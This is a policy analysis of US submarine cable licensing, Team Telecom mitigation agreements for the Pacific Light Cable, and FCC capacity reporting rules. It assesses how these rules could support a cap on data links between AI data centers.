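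On June 17, 2020, Team Telecom advised the FCC to reject the Hong Kong landing and Pacific Light Data's part in the cable. In the Department of Justice press release *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network System's ...*, the agencies cited the Chinese government's efforts to acquire Americans' personal data and Dr. Peng Group's relationship with Chinese intelligence services. They also feared that the cable would help make Hong Kong the region's main communications hub.

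The cable's capacity mattered to that last argument. It would have been the highest-capacity submarine link between the United States and Asia, and the agencies expected its speed and short delay to draw traffic bound for other Asian countries through Hong Kong. They opposed any direct link to Hong Kong rather than asking for a smaller or slower one. They were willing to accept the connections to Taiwan and the Philippines if Google and Facebook signed mitigation agreements.

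The companies withdrew the application on August 27, 2020. The same day, the two American companies filed a new one that left out Hong Kong and their former partner. The FCC (2022) granted the license on January 26, 2022. By then, the applicants had disconnected an existing segment to Hong Kong.

The main cable has six fiber pairs. Google's subsidiary may operate one pair to Taiwan and Meta's may operate one to the Philippines, each with a design capacity of at least 24 Tbit/s. Junctions on the seabed direct all the traffic on these two pairs to their permitted destinations. The other four pairs stay unused. If they have the same capacity as the first two, the decision leaves about 96 Tbit/s idle, but the license doesn't cap the capacity of the two pairs in service.

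The FCC and the agencies gave more weight to the practical ability to affect the cable than to legal ownership. Pacific Light Data didn't have to sell its share; the agencies relied instead on cutting it off from the working parts of the system. When the FCC granted the license, the company still owned the four idle pairs, which gave it two-thirds of the votes on the main cable's common equipment. The FCC similarly excused Equinix, the data center company that owns the Los Angeles landing station, from holding a license because Google controls who may enter the locked cages where the equipment sits.

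### What Google and Meta agreed to

The Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google covers the fiber pair to Taiwan, and the department's *National Security Agreement* with Meta covers the pair to the Philippines. Both date from December 14, 2021, and share most of their wording. According to the FCC, the cable connects each company to its users, network sites and data centers.

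Google may not connect its fiber pair directly to any cable between Taiwan and Hong Kong, or otherwise arrange the segment to create "the equivalent of a direct fiber pair" from the United States to Hong Kong. Without the second ban, Google might have technically complied by ending the pair in Taiwan and joining it to someone else's Hong Kong fiber through equipment in the same building. Meta accepted similar limits on its pair. These clauses concern dedicated fiber, so ordinary internet traffic can presumably still travel from Taiwan to Hong Kong over other networks.

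The agreements require Google and Meta to pursue a wider spread of interconnection points, where they hand over data to other networks, in Asia, including in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, according to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*. An earlier, provisional agreement, which let Google start using the Taiwan segment in April 2020, called for network facilities that deliver traffic "as close as practicable" to its destination, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. If Google hands over data for Vietnam inside Vietnam, no other carrier has a reason to take it through Hong Kong. But a duty to "pursue" more handover points is much weaker than a ban on connecting a fiber, and harder to inspect.

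Every year, Google and Meta must assess the risk to sensitive data, both while it is on the cable and after it leaves. This later risk matters because neither company controls the networks that carry the data onward.

Google must be able to interrupt traffic to and from the United States, "in whole or in part", within 24 hours of notice, by disabling or disconnecting circuits at the landing station or elsewhere in the United States. It must also set up its systems so that it can cut the optical signal itself. Meta has the same duties for its fiber pair. Everything needed to stop the traffic is in the United States, so neither company would need help from Taiwan or the Philippines.

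Only one clause deals directly with capacity. If the consortium's technical experts notify its executive committee of a capacity upgrade, Google must tell the agencies within five days and meet them if they ask, but it doesn't need their permission. The clause may not cover an upgrade to the terminal equipment on Google's own fiber pair if that upgrade never goes before the consortium. Under Meta's version, the company only has to discuss an upgrade if the agencies have already received notice and ask for a meeting.

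Other clauses give the agencies the information and contacts they need to use their powers. Each company had to provide detailed maps of its segment within 60 days of signing. The maps had to show the land route from the landing station to other sites with cable equipment, every connection to another network, and the locations of data centers. A security officer, who must be a US citizen living in the United States, has to maintain a channel the agencies can use at any hour. The agencies can veto the choice of officer, and they must approve anyone before that person can enter the American facilities unescorted.

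Several clauses limit Pacific Light Data's role in the cable. It may not operate equipment or software for either company's segment, and neither company may help it gain a larger share of the cable. If Google has reason to believe that Pacific Light Data has tried to influence its management in a way meant to harm the cable, it must tell the agencies within 48 hours.

The FCC made both agreements conditions of the license. Breaking any commitment in them is grounds for declaring the license terminated without further action by the FCC, and may also lead to a fine. The FCC can therefore enforce a private contract through the licensing power in the 1921 Act. An agency could impose an interconnect cap on a submarine cable in the same way, but it would still have to show that the cap served one of the Act's purposes.

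### How long the reviews took

The public record gives the following times for the two cables.

| Application | Filed | End of the agencies' review | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Light, with Hong Kong | April 2017 | Advice to deny in part, June 2020 | About 38 months |
| ARCOS-1, first request | June 2018 | Applicants withdrew, October 2020 | About 29 months |
| Pacific Light, without Hong Kong | August 2020 | Final agreements filed, December 2021 | About 16 months |
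| ARCOS-1, second request | September 2021 | Advice to deny, November 2022 | About 14 months |

The last two applications went through the entire formal process. The FCC referred the second ARCOS-1 request on November 26, 2021, and received the committee's advice 368 days later. The second Pacific Light application took 461 days from referral to final agreements. Both took well over 210 days, although the committee may have met its deadlines if it spent the extra time waiting for complete answers. Both cables were unusually contentious, so they are a poor guide to how long a routine application takes.

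Cable owners, suppliers and lawyers told Analysys Mason in late 2025 that a new cable used to take about three years from planning to service and now takes more than five. One American cloud company attributed almost all of the increase to permits. A law firm described Team Telecom's process as "ad hoc, case specific and adversarial". Applicants complained most about open-ended questions and about agreements that the agencies negotiate afresh for each cable. These negotiations sometimes take place after construction has begun, when a new condition can mean rewriting contracts or changing equipment.

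These interviews are better evidence of what frustrates applicants than of who causes the delay. A cable also needs permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, environmental agencies and coastal states, so Team Telecom can't be responsible for all of the extra two years. Analysys Mason also estimates that slow permits could cost the US economy $151 billion to $301 billion between 2031 and 2035. It assumed that growth in the digital economy would be 5% to 10% lower, and did not measure how much a delayed cable reduces growth.

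In their 2025 filing with NTIA, the agencies answered similar complaints from earlier in the proceeding. They said the FCC regularly lets companies build their cables during a review, and that they support the practice. They agreed that the standard questions were out of date and asked the FCC to help revise them. They also supported sparing applicants redundant paperwork, but asked the FCC to consider that many cables that qualified for its existing 45-day track still had significant foreign participation and might need review. The FCC continued to refer those cables for review.

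Building during review saves time only if the agencies eventually approve the route. The Pacific Light consortium built its Hong Kong segment and could not use it. Analysys Mason counts that cable among three projects that companies had to abandon in whole or in part, at a combined cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Earlier notice of which routes were unacceptable would have helped the builders more than permission to start work.

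### Ten published standards in place of a negotiation

The June 2026 order offers that kind of notice. An applicant that meets ten published standards can presume that the FCC will not refer it to Team Telecom. As Greenberg Traurig summarizes them, the applicant must certify that:

1. It already holds a cable license, granted after November 27, 2020, that includes a mitigation agreement, and no new investor has acquired 10% or more of it since its last review.
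2. No company under a foreign adversary's control holds even a small share of the cable, below the 5% that triggers licensing, and the applicant has no financing or partnerships with such companies that affect the cable.
3. None of its senior officials is under a foreign adversary's control or will work on the cable from an adversary country.
4. It will forbid its customers, and their customers, from making deals that would let an adversary-controlled company install, own or manage SLTE on the cable.
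5. It will report its IRUs, leases and similar arrangements within 60 days of starting service and every year after that.
6. The cable will not connect directly to a cable that an adversary-controlled company owns or operates, or to one that lands in an adversary country.
7. It will follow enhanced cyber and physical security standards.
8. It will report specified security incidents within 72 hours.
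9. It will put heightened physical and logical controls on the cable system.
10. It will accept continuing checks on whether it complies.

The first standard changes in 2028. The qualifying license must then be no more than five years old, but it may itself have come through the fast track. A company that builds cables often enough could negotiate one agreement and then keep qualifying on standard terms, as long as its ownership stays stable.

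Team Telecom can still object, but only in "narrow and compelling circumstances" and only if it has credible concerns specific to the applicant or the cable. A separate exemption covers certain renewals and extensions if the agencies reviewed an earlier application from the same company in the previous three years. None of this took effect in September 2026, because the FCC delayed section 1.40001, its rule on referrals, along with the SLTE licensing rule.

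Published terms mainly help a qualifying company by letting it design a cable, choose suppliers and write customer contracts around them before it applies. The terms also make it harder for the agencies to demand more from one company than another without giving a reason, and they let the agencies spend their time on riskier cables. Under the sixth standard, the Pacific Light consortium would have known at the planning stage that a Hong Kong landing ruled out quick approval.

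The fast track does little for newcomers, because its first standard requires an applicant to already hold a license with a mitigation agreement. Google and Meta have held one since 2022. If Anthropic or OpenAI applied for its first submarine cable, it could not use the fast track, even if its owners were all American and its design was secure. Its application might not be referred to the committee anyway if it had little foreign ownership, but it could not count on that when planning the cable. INCOMPAS had asked for a broader exemption, covering any applicant that met reasonable character standards and any that the committee had cleared within the past 18 months. It also wanted the FCC to modify existing mitigation agreements by rule. Greenberg Traurig expects the standards to favor companies with stable, simple ownership over cables with many partners.

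Under the ten standards, the agencies lose the ability to fit terms to each case. The Pacific Light cable that the FCC licensed in 2022 would probably fail them, because a Hong Kong company with a Chinese parent still owned most of its fiber. A negotiated agreement could isolate that company and let the rest of the cable operate. The agencies also used the negotiation to influence where in Asia the companies handed over their traffic, and no general list would contain a term that specific.

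Standard terms are also easier to work around. An applicant can arrange its ownership to pass each test on paper, much as some chip companies found ways to stay within the export thresholds. The agencies keep a narrow right to object in such cases, but they will need to use it fairly quickly, because a fast track that often ends in an objection would bring back the uncertainty the FCC wants to remove.

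### Routing and shutdown clauses as models for a cap

In both cases the agencies asked who would control the link and where it would go. They treated capacity as a reason to worry about the Hong Kong route, but they responded by closing the route. An interconnect cap would instead limit how much capacity a link could have, and the existing clauses would need some changes to impose one.

The routing clauses are useful mainly because they ban equivalents. A cap could follow the form of the Hong Kong clause and forbid any combination of links, including parallel leases and routes through a third site, that gives two AI data centers the equivalent of a connection above the limit. Equivalence would be easier to judge for data rates than for routes, because an inspector could add up the capacity. The maps that Google and Meta must provide on request would help the inspector do this, because the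 maps extend inland past the landing station.

The duty to stop traffic "in part" is the closest thing in the agreements to a speed control. An operator can reduce a link's capacity by switching off some of its circuits. Suppose a 24 Tbit/s fiber pair carries 60 channels of 400 Gbit/s each. Switching off 59 of them would leave 400 Gbit/s, still 16 times the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To go lower, the operator would have to install slower equipment or limit the rate in its routers. A shutdown clause can therefore enforce a high cap with existing equipment, but a low cap needs more preparation.

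A notice period of 24 hours seems short enough for this purpose. If two sites exchanged gradients every 10 seconds, as in the DeepSeek-R1 example, they would complete 8,640 training steps before the link went down, or roughly 1% of a three-month run. For espionage, a day of uninterrupted access could do far more damage. The clause in the agreements is meant for emergencies, but a cap would have to stay in force for months or years, so it would need a standing condition on the equipment, with the shutdown power as a backup.

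The clause on capacity upgrades would need the biggest change. It gives the agencies notice after the experts have reported an upgrade, but enforcing a cap would require approval before anyone installs the new equipment. The clause would also have to cover upgrades by each user of the cable, whether or not the consortium discusses them.

A harder problem is that the review can rely on the same companies that an interconnect cap would restrict. In the Pacific Light case, the agencies relied on Google and Meta to keep a Chinese-owned company away from the cable. A cap would limit what Google and Meta do with their own link, even if no foreign company ever had access to it. The fast track would make this worse, because the experienced builders most likely to skip review include the companies with the largest AI data centers. If the FCC imposed a cap only through negotiated agreements, those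 companies could avoid it on their new cables. To prevent that, the FCC would have to include the cap in the routine conditions that apply to every license, including the blanket license for SLTE.

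## What operators must report about capacity

Anyone enforcing an interconnect cap would need regular figures on how much each link can carry. The FCC has published such figures for submarine cables going back to 2007. License holders and common carriers file a yearly report with the agency on how much capacity they own, rent and have switched on. In 2025 and 2026 the agency rewrote that report and added several others.

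### The yearly capacity report

Section 43.82 of the FCC's rules has long applied to companies with a license for a cable between the United States and a foreign country, and to common carriers with capacity on such a cable. The FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) requires them to report by March 31 the capacity they held on the previous December 31, in Gbit/s to one decimal place. A company officer must certify the figures. The company must keep its supporting records for three years, and FCC staff may audit them. A company that cannot count its capacity exactly may estimate it, normally to within 1%.

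For each cable, the company reports the capacity it owns, its net IRUs and its net leases, where "net" means what it has acquired from others minus what it has granted to them. Suppose a company owns 100 Gbit/s on a cable, sells an IRU for 30 Gbit/s and leases out another 10. It reports 100, −30 and −10, which leaves 60. If the IRU's buyer is a common carrier, it reports +30 and the two entries cancel out. If the lessee runs a private network and has no cable license, it files nothing, so the total omits its 10 Gbit/s.

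The company then divides its remaining capacity into activated and non-activated. In its 2025 order, the FCC also defined three broader measures. The table applies all five to an invented fiber pair whose equipment has room for 60 channels of 400 Gbit/s each. The owner has switched on ten of them.

| FCC term | What it counts | Invented fiber pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activated, or lit | Capacity in use, in reserve or ready for immediate use | 4 Tbit/s |
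| Non-activated, or unlit | Unused capacity that is not ready for immediate use | 20 Tbit/s |
| Available, or "current equipped" | Lit and unlit capacity together, with the equipment now in use | 24 Tbit/s |
| Planned | The capacity the owner intends to have in two years | 36 Tbit/s, if the owner plans to move to 600 Gbit/s channels |
| Design | The theoretical maximum with any equipment | 40 Tbit/s |

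Activated capacity includes capacity that serves customers, capacity for the company's own use, capacity it keeps in case another cable fails, and spare capacity it could use immediately. It therefore doesn't measure traffic, since a line can count as fully activated while it carries no data.

### The published totals

The FCC released its latest circuit capacity data, for the end of 2024, in December 2025. Its *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* covers the end of 2022, when 61 cables were in service, 11 of them in the Atlantic region.

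| Capacity at the end of 2022, in Tbit/s | All regions | Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Available, from reports on each cable | 5,274 | 1,271 |
| Planned for the end of 2024 | 6,803 | 1,571 |
| Owned, from each holder's report | 5,113 | 1,271 |
| Net IRUs | −316 | −193 |
| Net leases | −121 | −63 |
| Net capacity held | 4,676 | 1,015 |
| Activated | 781 | 338 |
| Non-activated | 3,895 | 677 |

If every buyer and seller filed, the IRUs and leases would each add up to zero. In the Atlantic they came to −256 Tbit/s, about a fifth of the capacity that the owners reported. Some of this may be error, but the most likely explanation is that some customers don't have to file, such as companies with private networks. AI developers that lease capacity for their own use would be in this group. The amount sold to such customers could be larger than the total suggests, because capacity that filers acquire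 from companies outside the rule offsets some of what they sell.

The large total for available capacity also needs careful reading. The operator of the Taino-Carib cable reported 120 Gbit/s for 2017 and 40,400 Gbit/s for 2018. A real upgrade of more than 300-fold is hard to believe. On December 28, 2018, three days before the reporting date, the FCC had clarified that "available" capacity included unlit capacity and meant the same as "design" capacity. Total capacity on all US international cables nearly tripled in 2018 and more than doubled in 2019. Some of the growth was surely real, but some operators had probably begun to report what their fiber could carry with better equipment.

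The 2025 definitions separate the two measures again. An interconnect cap would need the same distinction, because a limit on design capacity would outlaw most ordinary fiber, regardless of the equipment attached to it. Published capacity totals also differ. Analysys Mason's *Total US submarine cable capacity was 7107Tbit/s in 2023* (2025) gives a higher figure for 2023 than operators told the FCC they planned for the end of 2024. It may count different cables or use a different measure.

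Outsiders can check very little of this data for individual cables. A company that wants to keep its figures confidential ticks a box and certifies that publishing them would harm its competitive position. It doesn't have to justify the request unless somebody asks to see the data. For 2022, filers requested confidentiality for 57 of the 64 cables on the FCC's list, including every cable in the Atlantic region. The FCC publishes only regional totals for those 57 cables.

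### The end of the report on each cable

Until 2025, the FCC collected two sets of capacity reports. For each cable, one company filed an operator report on the whole cable's available and planned capacity, and each capacity holder filed a report on its own capacity. For 2022, 43 companies filed 64 operator reports. GU Holdings, a Google subsidiary, filed nine, more than any other company.

Microsoft and the North American Submarine Cable Association asked the FCC to drop the operator report. They argued that it repeated the holders' figures and forced companies that share a cable to reveal sensitive information to one another. The FCC agreed. For the end of 2025, companies filed only the holder report, which was due on March 31, 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026).

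The change ended a useful check, in which the FCC compared the operators' total for each region with the sum of what the owners reported. In the Atlantic for 2022, the two differed by only 0.25 Tbit/s. Across all regions, the owners' reports fell short by 162 Tbit/s, or 3.1%. That gap is small for a survey of national infrastructure, but it would be enough capacity to keep about 150 pairs of training sites synchronized at the rate in the DeepSeek-R1 example. The FCC now plans to calculate each cable's total by adding up the owners' figures. If an owner leaves something out, the total will be too low, and the FCC will have no second figure to check it against.

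The old check was never fully independent, because the operator often got its figures from the other owners. It also compared operators with owners, so it did not cover users. The sum of IRUs and leases is still a rough check on users. The FCC can also compare an owner's report with the design capacity in the cable's license, but that figure stays the same when someone replaces the equipment.

In exchange, the FCC gets more detail from each holder. Under the 2025 order, license holders and common carriers must:

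- report capacity on domestic submarine cables;
- give their own planned and design capacity on each cable;
- identify every fiber pair or share of spectrum that they have bought, sold or leased, with its landing points and the company that manages it;
- state whether they own or control SLTE at the US end, the foreign end or both.

The last duty applies even to a license holder with no capacity on the cable. One industry coalition argued that questions about SLTE would add work without improving security. The FCC replied that the answers would help Team Telecom choose which existing licenses to review. The FCC can now pass confidential figures to Team Telecom, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department without first giving companies a chance to object.

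These additions took effect on July 8, 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). The first reports to include them should therefore be due on March 31, 2027.

The third item comes closest to a list of links, but it omits each link's capacity, which a cap would require. The FCC chose not to ask for the capacity of each fiber pair or share of spectrum because the company already includes it in its total for the cable. The agency will know that a company leases a fiber pair between two landing points, and who manages the pair, but not whether it runs at 400 Gbit/s or 20 Tbit/s.

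Reporting capacity costs little. The FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2026), which it sent to the White House budget office, estimates that 133 companies will file and that each will spend 21 hours a year on it. Their staff time would cost about $89,000 in all, with another $12,000 for outside lawyers, and the FCC would spend about $47,000 on the results. The estimate uses a paralegal's wage, so it is too low if engineers have to assemble the figures. It also predates the blanket license for SLTE owners, who will have to report capacity once that rule takes effect. Even ten times the estimated cost would be a tiny fraction of the cost of a submarine cable.

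### Reports on ownership, routes and failures

Most of the other reports the FCC requires cover who controls a cable, where it runs and whether it works. Their deadlines differ, and reporting has not yet begun for several of them.

| What the FCC wants to know | Who reports | When | Status in late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns and operates SLTE | All cable license holders | Once | Not complete |
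| Ties to foreign adversaries | License holders with such ties | Every year | In force; first reports due by about January 8, 2027 |
| Leases and IRUs | Companies that use the fast track | Within 60 days of starting service, then every year | Not yet in force |
| Changed addresses or coordinates | License holders | After a change | Not yet in force |
| Security incidents | Companies that use the fast track | Within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
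| Service outages | License holders | After an outage | Adopted in 2016 |

The survey of SLTE owners is the most relevant of these to a cap. License holders will have to name the companies that own and operate SLTE on their cables, describe the landing stations, and disclose any equipment on the Covered List and any service provider that can reach the cable from a foreign adversary country. A license holder that investigates and still cannot find an answer, perhaps because a customer has resold its fiber, may certify what it knows and explain the gap. The FCC had not completed the survey when INCOMPAS (2026) filed its comments in late August.

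The yearly report on foreign adversaries started as an FCC proposal that every cable license holder report every three years. The FCC proposed this because a license lasts 25 years and the agency ordinarily learns of ownership changes only when a company files for something else, such as a sale or renewal. Companies objected to the work, especially those that already report to Team Telecom under mitigation agreements. The FCC narrowed the duty to license holders that a foreign adversary controls, companies on the Covered List, companies that have lost a license or been refused one on security grounds (and their affiliates), and holders whose cable lands in an adversary country. They must describe the cable and its owners, send a copy to Team Telecom and pay a $1,445 fee. The broader proposal would have been a better model for an interconnect cap, which would mostly bind American companies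 with no such ties.

According to the FCC, the duties in the table that were not yet in force come from the June 2026 order and, like the SLTE license, depend on the budget office's review. The notice of changed coordinates would keep the September 2026 route filings up to date. The FCC (2026) allowed a license holder to seek a waiver for those filings if it could show that the information was unavailable, so the map of older cables may have gaps.

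Outage reports would also help enforce a cap on capacity. The FCC (2016) required cable license holders to report outages through the same online system that it uses for other networks. When a link fails, its owner usually moves the traffic to another one, which may then run well above its normal rate. Suppose two data centers are connected by two links that normally carry 250 Gbit/s each, under a combined limit of 500 Gbit/s. If each link must be able to carry all the traffic when the other fails, the owner needs equipment for 1 Tbit/s. The authority would have to permit the spare capacity and check outage reports to confirm that the owner used it only when a link had failed.

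### What the reports leave out

An FCC official with access to every confidential filing could learn how much capacity Google or Microsoft holds on a given Atlantic cable, and how much of it is activated. A cap on links between AI data centers would also require four things that the filings do not include.

The official could not tell which data centers a link joins. Capacity reports identify cables and, from 2027, the landing points of some fiber pairs and shares of spectrum. The route filings add the location of the SLTE, but if that equipment is on the coast, neither filing shows where the data goes next. Neither filing covers links that run entirely over land.

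The reports don't show what a link carries. Companies report capacity as being for their own use or for their customers, whether it carries training gradients, backups or video. Since a company reports one total for each cable, a 25 Gbit/s link between two AI data centers could go unnoticed within a much larger figure. The MAREA cable had 178,000 Gbit/s of available capacity at the end of 2021, one of the few Atlantic figures in the FCC's tables from recent years. A permitted estimation error of 1% on a figure that size would be 1,780 Gbit/s, or the capacity of 71 such links.

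No operator reports actual traffic, so the existing reports are almost useless for a cap on data flow. The missing data matters less if the cap applies to equipment, because a regulator can then rely on activated or available capacity.

The reports are also too infrequent. A company that switches on a link on January 1, 2027 does not have to report it until March 31, 2028, as part of its capacity on December 31, 2027. A three-month training run could finish a year before the regulator saw the figures. If the company switched the equipment off before December 31, the capacity would never appear as activated. Updates at least every 90 days, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires, would shorten the delay but could still miss a short run. A cap would require companies to give notice before they changed a link, and to file periodic reports to confirm that they had given notice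 of every change.

### A register of links between data centers

To enforce a cap, a regulator would need a register with an entry for each link and a separate report from each end. Russia already requires declarations of cross-border lines, but the US reports are organized by cable and by company. The table shows a sample entry for a hypothetical link between two data centers that belong to the same AI company, under a combined limit of 500 Gbit/s for all links between them.

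| Field | Entry for the invented link | Closest US report today |
|---|---|---|
| Sites at the two ends | Site V in Virginia and Site O in Ohio | Route filings, which give SLTE locations for submarine cables |
| Who controls each end | The AI company, at both | Capacity report: whether the filer owns or controls SLTE |
| Fiber | One dark fiber pair, on a 20-year IRU from a carrier | Capacity report: fiber pairs bought, sold or leased |
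| Route | 620 kilometers, with coordinates and no connection to a third site | Route filings, for submarine cables |
| Terminal equipment | Two 400 Gbit/s units at each end, with serial numbers | None |
| Available capacity | 800 Gbit/s | Capacity report, by cable |
| Activated capacity | 400 Gbit/s; the second unit at each end is off | Capacity report, by cable |
| Planned changes | None in the next two years | Capacity report: planned capacity |
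| Declared use | Backups, copies of models and users' text | None |
| Traffic in each direction | Daily total and highest five-minute rate | None |
| Other links between the sites | One leased line of 100 Gbit/s | None |

The entry shows why a cap must specify the kind of capacity it limits. Together, the two links have 500 Gbit/s of activated capacity, which is exactly the limit. But the fiber pair has 800 Gbit/s available, so the company could exceed the limit by switching on equipment it has already installed. If the cap applied to available capacity, the company would have to remove the second pair of units and would lose its spare. The regulator might therefore prefer to seal those units until one of the others failed.

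If both ends of a link report, the regulator can look for contradictions. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry at most 4,320 terabytes a day in each direction.

| | Site V reports | Site O reports |
|---|---|---|
| Available capacity | 800 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s |
| Activated capacity | 400 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s |
| Data from V to O | 1,080 terabytes sent | 1,079 terabytes received |
| Data from O to V | 3,240 terabytes received | 5,400 terabytes sent |

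Both sites report the same available capacity, and the one-terabyte difference in data sent from V to O could come from lost data or slightly mismatched clocks. The other two rows need an explanation. A link works only if equipment is running at both ends, so Site O's second unit should have nothing to communicate with. But Site O sent 1,080 terabytes more than a 400 Gbit/s link can carry in a day. Either Site V has switched on its second unit and is underreporting what it receives, or some of the data is going to a third site. If Site V's second unit is on, the two sites have 900 Gbit/s between them, far above the limit. An inspector could start by checking that unit.

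The same company controls both ends of the link here, so matching reports are much weaker evidence because it can make false figures agree. The regulator would need records from someone else. The carrier that leased out the fiber can confirm the route and endpoints, but not the data rate. The equipment supplier can confirm how many units it sold and how fast they are. A regulator-controlled meter on each site's total external connection could reveal traffic that the company's reports on individual links omit.

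Comparing reports from the two ends also cannot reveal a link that neither end has reported. Every carrier should therefore have to list in the register the fiber and capacity it provides to AI data centers. If a fiber pair appears on a carrier's list but not on the company's, the regulator has found an undeclared link. This works only for rented fiber. To find fiber that a company lays itself, the regulator would have to check construction permits and inspect the places where cables enter the building.

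## Links within one country

A fiber line between Virginia and Ohio falls under the Communications Act of 1934, not the Cable Landing License Act, even if it joins two of the largest AI data centers in the country. The 1934 act also requires permission for new lines, but the FCC grants it automatically to carriers, and companies that carry only their own data don't need it.

### The permission carriers already have

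Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier may not build, acquire or operate an interstate line, or transmit over one, unless the FCC certifies that "public convenience and necessity" require it. The FCC may refuse the certificate or attach conditions to it.

The act defines a line as "any channel of communication established by the use of appropriate equipment". That wording would suit an interconnect cap fairly well, because equipment is what turns a dark fiber into a channel. But section 214 also contains exemptions that would take out much of what a cap has to cover:

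- A channel that an operator makes by joining existing channels is not a new line. A carrier with links from site A to site C and from C to site B could connect A to B without a certificate.
- A carrier may install or replace equipment without a certificate if it builds nothing new and doesn't make its service worse. An upgrade from 400 Gbit/s to 20 Tbit/s would qualify.
- Local, branch and terminal lines of up to ten miles (16 kilometers) need no certificate. Neither does a line within a single state, unless it is part of an interstate line.

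The last exemption covers some of the best sites for split training, because signal delay hardly matters over such short distances.

In 1999 the FCC gave every domestic carrier "blanket" authority to build, operate and lease lines. The aim was to promote competition by letting companies enter the market without an application, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), the notice in which it now proposes to narrow that authority. The FCC kept the power to withdraw the authority from a carrier that abused it. But because carriers don't apply, the agency has no occasion to examine a new carrier or route.

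Buying a whole carrier still requires an application to the FCC. In July 2026, for example, the FCC invited comments on a change of owner at a fiber company, in *Applications Filed for the Transfer of Control of Future Fiber Parent, L.P* (2026). An AI company buying such a carrier would probably face the same process. But the carrier could lease the AI company a fiber pair across five states without applying to the FCC.

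### How courts tell a common carrier from a private one

Section 214 applies only to common carriers, which the act defines as carriers "for hire". A company that moves data between its own buildings is not selling transmission, so it falls outside the definition regardless of the size of its network.

The harder cases involve companies that sell transmission to a few customers. Courts decide them with a test from two rulings that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., issued in 1976, both in cases brought by the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners. A court asks:

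1. Does the law compel the company to serve everyone?
2. If not, does the company in practice offer its service to anyone who could use it? A company that decides case by case "whether and on what terms to deal" does not.
3. Do the customers choose what they send?

A company is a common carrier if the answer is yes to the third question and to at least one of the other two. The test applies to each service separately, so one company can be a common carrier when it sells phone lines and a private carrier when it negotiates a special deal for fiber.

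In 1994 the same court rejected the FCC's reasoning for refusing, under section 214, to let several regional telephone companies stop providing dark fiber. The companies had provided it to particular customers under individual contracts. They had filed the contracts with the FCC, but the court found that filing a contract did not turn an individual deal into an offer to the public. In 1999 the court upheld the FCC's decision that an AT&T subsidiary could sell capacity on a submarine cable in the US Virgin Islands as a private carrier.

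Companies usually negotiate long leases of dark fiber one by one, so many of the deals connecting AI data centers are probably private carriage on both sides. A standard 400 Gbit/s line that a carrier sells to anyone is more likely to be common carriage. Common carriage is therefore a poor boundary for a cap, because the parties can influence which law applies by how they write the contract. The courts designed the test to decide who owes duties to the public, and the speed of a link is not part of it.

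### Permits to dig

Anyone who lays new fiber over a long distance needs many permissions, but few of them come from telecom regulators. Cities control their streets, and state transportation departments control the land beside highways. Railroads and private landowners charge for access to their land. The builder may need a right of way from the Bureau of Land Management on federal land and a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers where the route crosses rivers or wetlands. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets states and cities manage public rights of way and charge fair compensation, but bars them from using that power to keep a company from offering telecom service.

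These offices want to know how deep the trench is, how long the road will be closed and who will repair it. The data rate doesn't affect any of these. A permit also covers a piece of ground, so a company that replaces the equipment at the two ends of an old cable usually doesn't need a new permit.

### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta into what it calls a superfactory, which can train a model across both sites. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Light in fiber takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far. Microsoft accepted the delay because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space at any single site, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

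The sites communicate over a dedicated fiber network of 120,000 miles. Microsoft built some of the fiber for this network and reused some it had acquired years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The mileage gives little idea of the link's capacity because network builders usually count each strand separately. A single 700-mile cable with 171 strands would count as about 120,000 miles. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a data rate for the link.

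Nor does Microsoft appear to have published a list of its permits. The table shows what the law would generally require for each step.

| Step | Permission from the FCC | Other permission |
|---|---|---|
| Build new fiber for its own traffic | None | Rights of way, road and environmental permits |
| Lease dark fiber from a carrier | None for Microsoft; blanket authority covers the carrier if the lease is common carriage | The carrier's consent |
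| Reuse fiber it already holds | None | Usually none |
| Add a building for amplifiers along the route | None | Local zoning and building permits |
| Attach faster equipment at the two ends | None | Usually none |

Only construction steps involve a public authority. The step in the last row affects the bit rate most, and it requires no telecom permission.

Microsoft's customers complicate this a little because the company offers the network to AI developers who rent its computers, so some of the data on it belongs to other people. Microsoft would still have a good argument that it sells computing and that transmission is only part of that service. The FCC doesn't treat cloud companies as common carriers just because they publish prices for moving data between regions, even though those prices look a bit like a carrier's price list.

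### The April 2026 proposal

On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed to take blanket authority away from companies on the Covered List. The proposal would also cover their subsidiaries and affiliates, including any company in which they own 10% or more. Several Chinese carriers had already lost their own authority, but the FCC's orders against them left their affiliates' blanket authority in place. An excluded company could still apply individually, and the FCC would send the application to Team Telecom. For companies already operating, the FCC is considering whether to revoke authority case by case or end it automatically after about six months.

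The notice asks for comment on several broader measures without committing the FCC to them. The agency might:

- exclude companies that a foreign adversary controls, even if they aren't on the Covered List;
- exclude any company that installs Covered List equipment from now on;
- forbid carriers to connect with excluded companies;
- forbid carriers to connect with any data center or point of presence that a Covered List company owns or operates;
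- forbid holders of many kinds of FCC license to do any business in the United States with companies that have lost or been refused international authority on security grounds.

A point of presence is a site where a network keeps equipment to connect with other networks, often inside an internet exchange. Chinese carriers still have several. China Telecom's American subsidiary lists eight, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. The subsidiary connects more than 30 US internet providers to China and nearby countries, according to a news report reposted on longform.social.

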